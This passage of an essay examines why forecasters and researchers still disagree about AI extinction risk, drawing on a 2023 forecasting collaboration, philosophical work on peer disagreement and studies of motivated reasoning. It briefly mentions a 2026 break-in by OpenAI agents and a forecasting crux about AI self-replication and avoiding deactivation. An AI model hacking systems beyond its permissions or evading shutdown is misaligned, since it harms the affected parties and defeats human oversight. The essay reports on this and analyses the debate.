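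One reader who accepted the second explanation still thought the result should trouble people concerned about AI risk. He wrote that if a long argument fails to convince intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. His point would be more persuasive if the superforecasters had earned those records by forecasting AI or distant events.

### Weaknesses of the design

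The result depended partly on how the researchers chose the sceptics. The sceptics came from the tournament, where they had already heard some of the case for concern and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. Such people are probably harder to persuade than other sceptics. The researchers recruited the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The study included few engineers who doubt that present methods will lead to AGI and few critics who put present harms first, so it cannot show how those groups would respond.

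The sceptics also put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, and the researchers gave them extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists. The experiment was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern could persuade the sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case could persuade the concerned group.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study and recommended participants and reading. Its researchers would also form the panel that decides whether AI caused a catastrophe. But if the funder's views had shaped the outcome, the sceptics would probably have moved towards concern, and they barely did.

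The definition of catastrophe caused more trouble because it left out a future in which AI permanently takes control but many people survive in a working economy. Most concerned researchers would count that as an existential catastrophe. The definition also required a collapse to last a million years. The concerned group's 20% therefore probably understates how likely they thought humanity was to permanently lose its prospects. The gap remained when the researchers asked about something easier to picture, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32%, and the other group's was 1%.

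The conditional answers are less reliable than the main estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes and 17% when they had an hour. Individual answers in the hour-long round ranged from 6% to 90%. With only 22 participants, most of the crux rankings could also be due to chance. The finding that the groups stayed far apart is much more reliable, because their estimates never overlapped.

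### An evening at Harvard

People new to the subject are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how an audience at Harvard changed its answers during one evening in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

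About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
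| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had already heard more about AI risk changed their views less. This fits with a result from 2023, when eight weeks of discussion hardly changed the minds of forecasters who knew the arguments. But the figures for the self-described experts come from only two people who changed their answers.

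The study had no control group, and Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience at their own event. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after hearing the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. They didn't survey the audience again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely changed their beliefs, but an hour with one persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not he was right.

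Before the talk, newcomers in this self-selected audience gave risk estimates similar to those of people who knew the arguments well.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

The sceptics of 2023 said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Their best-known crux remains open until the end of 2030. The answer will be yes only if METR or a similar organisation concludes that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

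The break-in by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 was a real event of the kind the sceptics had asked for, but it doesn't settle the crux. An evaluator would have to find that an AI can acquire resources, replicate and avoid being switched off. An AI that breaks into a company's computers may be able to acquire resources, but the break-in doesn't show that it can do the other two. Models can now complete longer tasks, which makes those abilities more plausible because copying oneself and staying hidden take many steps, but METR's measurements of task length don't test for them.

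Another crux in the study fits the break-in more closely. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million to build, after it sought power. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance, and the median concerned participant 30%. The list of qualifying behaviour includes autonomous hacking. Whether the break-in counts depends on how autonomous the agents were and on what OpenAI did to the model afterwards, because a pause or tighter controls may not amount to disabling it. Even a clear yes would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate to only 0.20%.

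A yes on the replication crux would have a larger effect. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned median would stay at about 25%. The concerned estimate would fall from 250 times the sceptical one to 25 times, but the gap would still be 24 percentage points. Some sceptics might not move at all. One pointed out that an AI might only barely have these abilities, that it might never use them against people, and that the discovery would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Some concerned participants similarly said they would be reassured if evaluators caught such abilities in time.

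People are also unreliable at predicting their own reactions. The median concerned participant expected new AI policies to make little difference to the risk, but three of that group lowered their estimates within weeks because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. The sceptics may also have misjudged how they would react to an incident.

Some evidence suggests that the sceptical side has moved since 2023. The superforecasters on FRI's standing panel have raised their forecasts of AI's social impact, and they think a serious AI accident by 2050 is likely. But they made these forecasts before the break-in, and none was about extinction.

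A more direct test in the collaboration is whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, when surveyed again in 2030, will put the risk at 5% or more, about 13 times the original estimate.

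## Can well-informed, honest people go on disagreeing?

In 2023, a group of forecasters concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptical ones argued for eight weeks and ended almost as far apart as they began. According to a theorem from 1976, two rational people who trust each other and start from the same assumptions could not still disagree after such a conversation. AI researchers are not the perfect reasoners the theorem assumes, but if that doesn't justify their continued disagreement, at least one side is keeping its estimate for reasons that have little to do with the truth.

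### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann considers two people with a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probability to every event if they had the same information. Each then learns something privately and updates to a new probability, called a posterior. Aumann proves that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If the two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge, even if neither person explains their evidence.

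The proof starts with all the situations that are possible given only what is common knowledge. One person's posterior must be the same in all of them, say 70%, or it would not be common knowledge. That person's average probability over these situations is therefore also 70%. If the other person's posterior is 40% in all of them, their average is 40%. But with a common prior, both averages are the probability of the same event over the same set of situations, so they must be equal.

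Two people can each know the other's posterior and still disagree. Aumann's abstract example of this can be restated with cards. Someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, and cards 1 and 4 win a prize. Nora learns only whether the card is from the lower or upper pair. Tom learns only whether it is card 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The card drawn is 1.

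| | Cards possible for Nora | Nora's chance of a prize | Cards possible for Tom | Tom's chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| After Tom announces 1/3 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| After Nora repeats 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |

Before they talk, each can already work out what probability the other gives to a prize. But Tom can't be sure that Nora knows his. As far as he knows, the card might be 3, and then Nora would think it might be 4, in which case he would be certain of a prize. Once he announces 1/3, both know that the card is not 4. If it were 3, Nora would now drop to zero. She stays at 1/2, so Tom rules out card 3 and moves to 1/2 too.

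Aumann's other illustration is a coin of unknown bias. Two people who consider every bias equally likely each toss it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. They estimate the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If each had instead tossed the coin four times, and one had got three heads and the other three tails, their estimates would again be 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knew how many tosses the other had made, they couldn't immediately infer each other's results, and would have to keep exchanging revised estimates until they agreed.

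Agreement reached by exchanging probabilities doesn't guarantee a good answer. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, look only at their own, and want to know whether the coins match. Both say 50%, and repeating it teaches them nothing, even though they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. AI researchers who exchanged only their p(doom)s could likewise agree without learning each other's evidence.

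### Are disagreements honest?

The economists Cowen and Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) that the theorem applies to ordinary people far more than its assumptions suggest. In their example, John and Mary see a car speed away. He thinks it was an old tan Ford, and she thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, they both have a reason to favour her impression. If they aren't sure whose eyesight is better, they can pool what they know about that too.

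Other researchers have weakened Aumann's assumptions. John and Mary don't have to be certain that they have understood each other. If they think there is only a small chance of a misunderstanding or a lie, their estimates can differ only by a small amount. If this possibility were the only reason two AI researchers gave estimates of 1% and 50%, at least one of them would have to think there was about a 49% chance of a misunderstanding or a lie.

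The argument against agreeing to disagree can also apply to people who are biased. Cowen and Hanson imagine a company whose sensible chief executive treats the reports of its many irrational employees as data and corrects for their slant. Two such companies would not knowingly go on contradicting each other, and the same should hold for two people who can suspect their own first impressions. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, extends the result to people who lack the computing power to reason perfectly. If their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree about an average error, which private information about the world does not help settle.

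The theory implies that once Mary has given her estimate, she should not be able to predict whether John's next one will be higher or lower than hers, because she has already allowed for everything she knows about his opinion. In practice, a concerned researcher who has just put the risk at 50% can be almost sure that a sceptic will reply with a lower number.

The common prior is the only assumption essential to the theory. Since theorists disagree about which differences in priors are rational, Cowen and Hanson ask the easier question of whether people meet the standards they apply to others. They call a disagreement dishonest, even if no one is lying, when it arises mainly because the people in it systematically break those standards.

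Cowen and Hanson argue that most people start out believing, with little evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Such self-flattery, combined with chance differences in how people first encounter a subject, could produce endless disagreements. Yet people readily criticise it when they see it in a manager or a judge. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people don't meet the standards they apply to others, and that self-deception usually hides this from them.

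They also suggest why people would give up some accuracy. A scientist who overrates a project may work harder on it, and someone who defends an original position can show intelligence and independence. When they informally asked academics about trying to disagree less, many said it would feel dishonest or risk paralysing self-doubt.

### Different priors and imperfect reasoners

The simplest reply is that people need not share a prior. Bayesians treat rational beliefs as probabilities that people update on evidence, and many of them accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Two people with different priors could then have the same evidence, respect each other completely and still disagree.

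Cowen and Hanson answer that few people really accept that every prior is rational, because almost any belief would then be rational too. We also expect a person to keep the same prior from one day to the next. They ask why John should trust his prior if he got it by chance and could as easily have got Mary's. If he discovered that a memory error had changed one of his beliefs, he would want to correct it.

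But the argument from self-flattery doesn't fit every difference in priors. A sceptic about AI may distrust all arguments with many steps, including his own, and a concerned researcher may think history is a poor guide to new technology, no matter who cites it. Neither habit favours the person who has it, so neither person is breaking a standard they apply to others. Cowen and Hanson show that self-favouring priors could explain persistent disagreement. Showing that they explain the disagreement about AI would require finding out whether AI researchers discount their opponents' views more than those opponents' records justify.

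The other reply is that real people can't infer someone's evidence from a number as Tom did. He knew exactly what Nora could have learned, but nobody knows that about an AI researcher who says 50%. The figure might come from years of technical work or from a few persuasive friends. Aumann accepts that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and he thinks this could explain why disagreement persists even if people have common priors.

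AI researchers can be excused for not agreeing exactly, but they still shouldn't ignore each other. A sceptic who can't tell how a colleague reached a 50% estimate of the risk still knows that an informed person reached it, and should expect that colleague to know some things he doesn't. It is much harder to say how far the sceptic should revise his own estimate.

### How shared evidence can drive people apart

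More evidence does not always lead people to agree, and their opinions can diverge even when they reason without error. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) observe in *Diverging Opinions* that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and grow further apart over time.

Suppose three researchers each start with a 50% credence that the risk from AI is high, and several years then pass without a disaster. They disagree about how likely such calm would be:

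| What the researcher expects of a dangerous AI | Chance of calm if risk is high | Chance of calm if risk is low | Credence in high risk after the calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of smaller disasters first | 0.30 | 0.90 | 25% |
| Little warning | 0.90 | 0.95 | about 49% |
| Good behaviour until it can win | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 51% |

The researcher who expects smaller disasters initially gave high risk with calm a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and low risk with calm 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After seeing calm, this researcher puts the probability of high risk at 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The researcher who expects little warning puts it at 0.45/0.925, or about 49%. They started with the same estimate of the risk, saw the same thing and updated correctly, yet they now differ by 24 percentage points. The last researcher's estimate rose, while the other two fell.

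This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which assumes a common prior over everything, including how likely calm would be in each case. These researchers agreed only about the risk itself. Telling each other their new credences would not be enough to make them agree, but they could usefully argue about how much warning to expect.

If such periods kept passing quietly, and the chances stayed the same each time, the gap between the first two researchers would widen to about 43 points after four periods and then slowly close. After 50 quiet periods, the researcher who expects little warning would be down to 6%. But AI systems change so quickly that evidence from one period may have little bearing on the next.

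The same figures determine how each researcher should react to a disaster. The one who expected smaller disasters gave one a 70% chance if the risk was high and 10% if it was low, so a disaster would raise that researcher's credence in high risk from 50% to 88%. It would raise the credence of the researcher who expected little warning to only 67%. Someone who finds years of calm very reassuring should therefore find an accident very alarming. A person who reacts strongly to one but barely to the other is not updating correctly, and outsiders could detect this if researchers wrote down their expectations in advance.

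### Giving a peer equal weight

Philosophers usually discuss a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and neither seems to be the better judge. Such people are called epistemic peers. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, describes two friends who work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, though they have equally good records and are equally sober. Almost everyone agrees that both should become much less confident in their answers.

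The philosopher Adam Elga generalises this in what he calls the equal weight view. On this view, when you disagree with someone about a question, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right if the two of you disagreed. If the other person is a peer, that probability is 50%.

Elga supports this by asking what would happen if you favoured your own judgement. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that you are right. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you are a much better judge than your friend without learning who won any of the races. Your friend could reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. Elga argues that this would be absurd, so you were never entitled to be 70% confident.

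Two AI researchers who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 50% would end up at 25.5% if they gave both estimates equal weight by taking a simple average. They could also give them equal weight by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which would put them at about 9%. Christensen describes a case in which both people should end up outside the range between their estimates. Suppose you are 92% confident of something, after allowing for the possibility that you have made a mistake, and you then learn that an equally competent friend has independently reached 91%. This makes a mistake less likely, so you should probably rise above 92%.

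### Do the researchers count as peers?

Elga's critics object that the equal weight view would force people to give up nearly all their political and philosophical convictions. He replies that people seldom count their opponents as peers on such questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls and what part rights should play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she still doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If she also sets aside all the related questions, she has too little left to judge Beth by.

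The dispute about AI risk seems to be tied to disagreements about other questions in the same way. A researcher who puts the risk at 50% probably also thinks that a colleague who puts it at 1% is wrong about whether training produces goals nobody chose, how suddenly abilities might appear and whether people would get a second chance. The colleague thinks the same of her. Neither regards the other as a peer about the risk, so on Elga's view neither has to move to a figure midway between the two estimates.

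Elga concedes that this means deferring most to people who already agree with you on related matters. He insists that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view would make most people defer far more than they do now. Still, it allows both researchers to keep roughly the same opinions, which is very permissive when at least one of them has badly misjudged the risk.

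The argument for moving toward a peer's view is stronger when disagreements are narrow. Suppose two researchers accept all of Carlsmith's probabilities except the chance that a serious AI failure grows until nearly all of humanity loses power. One gives this 40% and the other 80%, so their estimates of the overall risk are 5.1% and 10.3%. Because they agree on the other probabilities, each has good reason to treat the other as a peer on this one. If both moved to 60%, both would put the overall risk at 7.7%.

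Christensen's independence principle is stricter for the researchers whose estimates are 1% and 50%. Under it, you may not use the reasoning behind your own opinion on the disputed question to judge how much another person's opinion should count. Without such a rule, you could dismiss any number of experts by arguing that you are right and they disagree with you, so they must be wrong.

The researcher at 50% may then consider how long her colleague has studied AI, how accurate his forecasts have been and whether he was tired or careless. But she must not count his doubts about instrumental convergence against him if her own estimate depends on that idea. On the remaining evidence, the two would often look equally reliable, since no one has been able to tell from short-term forecasting scores or credentials which side is better at estimating the risk of extinction. Both should then become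 much less confident in their own figures.

A person can sometimes reasonably keep an answer that someone else disputes. Suppose one of Christensen's diners does the sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, and gets $43 every time. His friend seems to have done the same but says the answer is $45. He may reasonably suspect that she is joking or unwell, since he knows that he isn't joking but can't be as sure about her. He could have planned this reasoning before he saw the bill, so it doesn't depend on the disputed answer. But it works only because the method is so reliable that an honest disagreement would be very strange. Nobody has a method that reliable for estimating p(doom), and honest disagreement about it is common.

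*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives several counterexamples to the independence principle and proposes a revised version. For AI, it is unclear how much counts as the reasoning behind an estimate. If that reasoning includes every related belief about technology, human institutions and evidence, setting it aside leaves too little to judge by, which is the problem Elga raised.

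### Does it matter who read the evidence correctly?

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once two people have formed their opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person says 20% while a peer misjudges it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should split the difference and move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that both must move equally far when only one made a mistake.

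Two people could also confirm each other's errors. If the evidence supports a probability of 30% but they say 70% and 90%, splitting the difference gives 80%. An unjustified opinion would then count as reasonable just because two overconfident people had met. This is a real worry in AI research, where many people on each side talk mostly to colleagues who agree with them.

Kelly thinks that even a person who judged correctly should take other people's disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently decides that it is flawed. They are wrong, but she should still become less certain. He calls their verdicts higher-order evidence, which here means evidence about whether she has reasoned well. On his total evidence view, what a person should believe depends on both the original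 evidence and the higher-order evidence, and there is no general formula for how much weight each should get.

If the shared evidence about AI supported about 5%, the researcher at 1% would have to move much less than the one at 50%, but if it supported 40%, the researcher at 1% would have to move more. This seems to be what an ideal judge would say about them, but it gives the researchers little guidance, because each already thinks the evidence supports a figure close to their own.

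Christensen accepts much of Kelly's criticism but denies that it refutes conciliation, the general view that disagreement with peers should make people less confident. A rule about how to respond to disagreement covers only one piece of evidence and can't correct every earlier mistake. The person who misjudged the evidence had other reasons to revise their view further, whatever the peer thought.

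He adds that the same fact can carry different weight for different people. Someone who may have taken a drug that ruins algebraic reasoning should doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but this gives a bystander who solves the same problem no reason to doubt her own answer. A colleague's dissent likewise gives me reason to think I have made an error, and I can't use my own opinion to check itself. The researcher at 1% therefore can't count the dispute as one vote for each side and then break the tie with her own reading of the original evidence.

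Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence supports exactly one reasonable probability. If you assign 70% and a colleague assigns slightly less, and each of you accepts the other's figure as reasonable, it is hard to see why either of you should change it. This could excuse small differences in p(doom). But the odds for 1% and 50% differ by a factor of 99. To call both figures reasonable on the same evidence, you have to allow priors, or readings of the evidence, that differ by that much. Bayesians who accept any coherent prior would allow this, but they would also have to allow a p(doom) of one in a trillion.

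Standing firm also has a practical drawback. In Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin describes two expert palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about evidence that both know how to assess. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to check his work or look for better methods.

### Does conciliation defeat itself?

Philosophers disagree about conciliation too, and many of them regard each other as peers. Suppose someone who is 90% confident in the equal weight view meets an equally able critic who is 10% confident in it. By her own rule, she should drop to 50%, but then she no longer has a firm reason to apply the rule. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, concludes that the equal weight view is hard to believe because some people reject it.

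Elga came to think that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice when people disagree about disagreement itself. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007), he therefore favours a partly conciliatory view, on which people should give ground about many subjects but not about the right response to disagreement. To make this exception look less arbitrary, he imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* always rates itself the best consumer ratings magazine. If it recommended a rival whose ratings contradicted its own, readers could not follow all its advice.

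Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that if conciliationism is almost certainly hopeless, philosophers should abandon it as they would any other view. *More hope for conciliationism* defends a weaker claim, that some conciliatory view probably follows if higher-order evidence should affect people's ordinary beliefs at all. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said he is much less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, though he joked that he was still a bit more confident than the view allows.

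The objection is serious for anyone who is certain of the equal weight view, but it doesn't justify AI researchers in ignoring each other. Suppose both think it equally likely that they should move to the simple average of 25.5% and that they should stay put. If they hedge by going halfway, the sceptic moves from 1% to about 13% and the concerned researcher from 50% to about 38%. Because they doubt how to respond to disagreement, each moves only half as far, but the gap between them still shrinks from 49 points to about 25.

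### Should everyone adopt the expert average?

In a 2017 essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty*, the physician Gregory Lewis argues for a much more general kind of deference. He thinks that on most questions people should give hardly any weight to the view they find most convincing, and should adopt something close to an idealised consensus of experts. He recommends keeping two estimates, one based on how the matter looks to you and one that also takes account of everyone else's opinion. You can offer the first in discussion and use the second to make decisions. This answers the common worry that nobody would produce new ideas if everyone deferred.

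Lewis's best argument is that an average estimate is usually more accurate than most of the individual estimates behind it, because their errors partly cancel out. A person who departs from the average needs some reason to think that he is an exception, and most people who think so are wrong. If both of our researchers followed this argument and took the latest AI Impacts median as the consensus, they would move to 10%, the sceptic from 1% and the concerned researcher from 50%.

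Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against deferring to experts out of modesty. He thinks experts can share an error if the people who could correct it gain nothing by doing so. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he considered far too tight. The officials who set it had little personal incentive to change it, so he thought an outsider could reasonably side with their critics. When the bank later loosened its policy and the economy improved, he took this as support for his judgement. He recommends asking how an institution rewards accuracy before trusting its consensus.

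By that test, the average p(doom) deserves little trust, since nobody can collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction. The LessWrong Wiki suggests that, outside well-functioning prediction markets, people can probably approximate Aumann's kind of agreement only through careful discussion, and a market on human extinction couldn't pay its winners. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to trust the consensus less, but it isn't by itself a reason to trust him more, because people who dissent from the average get no better feedback than those whose estimates make it up.

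AI researchers and superforecasters have also given very different medians, so there is no single average to adopt. Anyone who follows Lewis must first decide whose opinions count, and concerned and sceptical people would probably choose different experts. His approach is more useful as a warning against extreme confidence than as a way to settle on a number.

### When shared standards run out

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that some disputes cannot be resolved rationally. Ordinary arguments work because both sides share background beliefs and preferences, including ways of deciding who is right. In a deep disagreement, the two sides disagree about that background. Fogelin thought that disputes over abortion and affirmative action could be like this, even when neither side was biased, ignorant or confused. The two sides could still try to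 persuade each other, but not with reasons that both already accepted as reasons.

More facts about computers may not settle some parts of the AI dispute, because people disagree about which facts would matter. Andreessen and Yudkowsky's dispute over whether stories about superintelligence can be tested is partly about what counts as evidence, and so was the 2023 groups' dispute over which claims are extraordinary.

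Still, most people in this dispute accept probability theory, experiments and the value of accurate forecasts. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can usually name observations that would change their minds, even if they disagree about how much. Fogelin's description fits only if they have no shared way to test the standards themselves, and here they probably have one. If they disagree about whether to trust long arguments for unprecedented events, they can collect past arguments of that kind on subjects other than AI and count how many turned out to be right. They might quarrel over which cases to include, but they could agree on the selection rules before anyone looked up the outcomes.

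## How much of the disagreement is motivated reasoning?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that people steer, usually without noticing, toward a conclusion they want. Almost everyone in the dispute over AI risk has something at stake, such as pay, grants or a reputation, so each side can explain the other's estimates this way. The explanation is true only if people would have judged the evidence differently had they wanted something else, and psychologists have found this hard to show even in simple experiments.

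### How a wish affects reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Their desires influence which memories they search for, which rules of inference they use and how much proof they demand.

Suppose an engineer would like the risk from AI to be small. He easily remembers past predictions of doom that failed. He reads an alarming study until he finds a flaw, but accepts a reassuring one after reading only the summary. Every flaw he finds may be real, and he feels objective because he has told himself nothing false. His mistake is checking alarming studies harder than reassuring ones. A safety researcher could make the same mistake in reverse.

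In an experiment Kunda describes, people read an article claiming that caffeine is dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women who read that the health risk was mild. Those women had as much experience with caffeine, but less reason to want the article to be wrong.

People engaged in motivated reasoning still have to justify their conclusions, but this doesn't constrain them much in the dispute about AI, where informed people can find respectable arguments for risk estimates below 1% and above 50%.

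### Skin cream and handguns

One might hope that skilled reasoners are less prone to this. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported the opposite. They measured the political views of 1,111 American adults and their numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Each person then read the results of one invented study, either of a skin cream's effect on rashes or of whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these figures:

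| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the data favour gun control. But most people don't work out the percentages. They notice that 223 is larger than 75, or larger than 107, and conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

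Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the handgun ban. Numerate people did much better than others on the handgun question when the correct answer suited their politics, but hardly better when it didn't. As a result, people with high numeracy were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points.

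Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the extra work only when the easy answer is unwelcome. If so, expertise might make motivated reasoning about AI worse. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

Later studies mostly failed to find the numeracy effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team that replicated it, six studies that did not, and three with mixed results. Kahan and a co-author had argued that small or unrepresentative samples might explain such failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues checked with one of the original researchers that their sample would be representative enough. They then tested 2,355 Americans on gun control and four other political topics.

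People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. This gap was the same at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

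Other experiments suggest that even the basic political effect depends on the subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who solved similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little evidence of motivated reasoning across a range of disputed scientific issues. By contrast, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports a bias toward people's existing attitudes and no clear sign that numeracy changed it.

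How hard the evidence is to interpret also matters. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave British participants a table of data on whether Muslim prayer rooms increase support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the political bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People seem to follow evidence when it is clear and fall back on their beliefs when it is hard to interpret, and evidence about the long-term risk from AI is very hard to interpret.

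These experiments make it plausible that political loyalty shifts people's judgement by about ten percentage points on a difficult problem. They do not support the popular idea that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task, so the results are weak evidence about specialists who have studied a question for years.

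### Why different priors look like bias

A person can judge evidence against their view more harshly without wanting that view to be true. Suppose two researchers are about to read a report on whether the risk from AI is high. One thinks there is a 90% chance that it is, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that the report is reliable, in which case its conclusion is true. An unreliable report would be equally likely to conclude that the risk is high or that it is not. They then read the report, which concludes that the risk is high.

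| | Credence in high risk, before | Credence in high risk, after | Trust in the authors, before | Trust in the authors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 90% | 96% | 50% | 64% |
| Sceptical | 10% | 25% | 50% | 17% |

The sceptical researcher gave a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to an alarming report from reliable authors and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to one from unreliable authors. Since the report is alarming, the researcher now puts the chance that its authors are reliable at 0.05/0.30, or 17%, down from 50%. The concerned researcher, by the same arithmetic, trusts them more than before. Each could correctly accuse the other of judging the authors by their conclusion, but both have followed the rules of probability.

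Simulations can produce the same pattern on a larger scale. The simulated agents in *Knowledge through social networks* judge a source's reliability by how well its claims fit what they already believe. They have no feelings or wishes, yet they can become polarised, and some treat evidence for a claim as evidence against it. The paper concludes that treating welcome and unwelcome evidence differently is not enough to support a charge of motivated reasoning, which ideally needs direct evidence of emotion.

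Randomly swapping a study's results doesn't by itself separate political motivation from prior belief. A handgun study that suits a liberal's politics usually also agrees with what that liberal already believed about handguns, so swapping the results changes the fit with both. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that standard designs in this field often undermine causal conclusions. *Reasoning about climate change* makes the related point that if a political effect disappears once researchers account for people's prior beliefs, it is no positive evidence of motivated reasoning.

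Stagnaro and colleagues did control for prior beliefs, and the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This is fairly good evidence that loyalty matters in itself. But such a correction can overstate the effect of loyalty if the researchers measure the priors badly, because some of the priors' effect will look like loyalty. It can also understate the effect if loyalty shaped the priors in the first place, because correcting for them then hides some of the bias.

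The same ambiguity arises in the debate about AI risk. When a sceptic finds fault with every alarming experiment, an outsider who sees only the criticism can't tell whether the sceptic is protecting a reputation or reasonably thinks that a surprising result is more often a mistake than a discovery.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

People who work at AI companies receive salaries and often shares, and their careers depend on the industry's growth, so the simplest prediction is that they will underestimate the danger. The few industry respondents in Field's survey were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but they also firmly supported safety work, which one would not expect if they were trying to protect the industry.

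Pay could have a subtler effect on employees who accept that AI is dangerous. They may still want to believe that their own work makes it safer, or that somebody worse would build it if they stopped, because then they can keep their jobs despite their worries. These beliefs may also be true, and some people joined a company because they already held them.

Safety researchers depend on grants and employers that exist because someone thinks the risk is serious. Their work can also give them status within a close community and a sense that they are helping to save the world. If these incentives bias their judgment, their risk estimates should be high and should not fall when the news is good. The evidence only partly fits. Just over half of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates, but the group's median stayed high enough to justify all their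 work.

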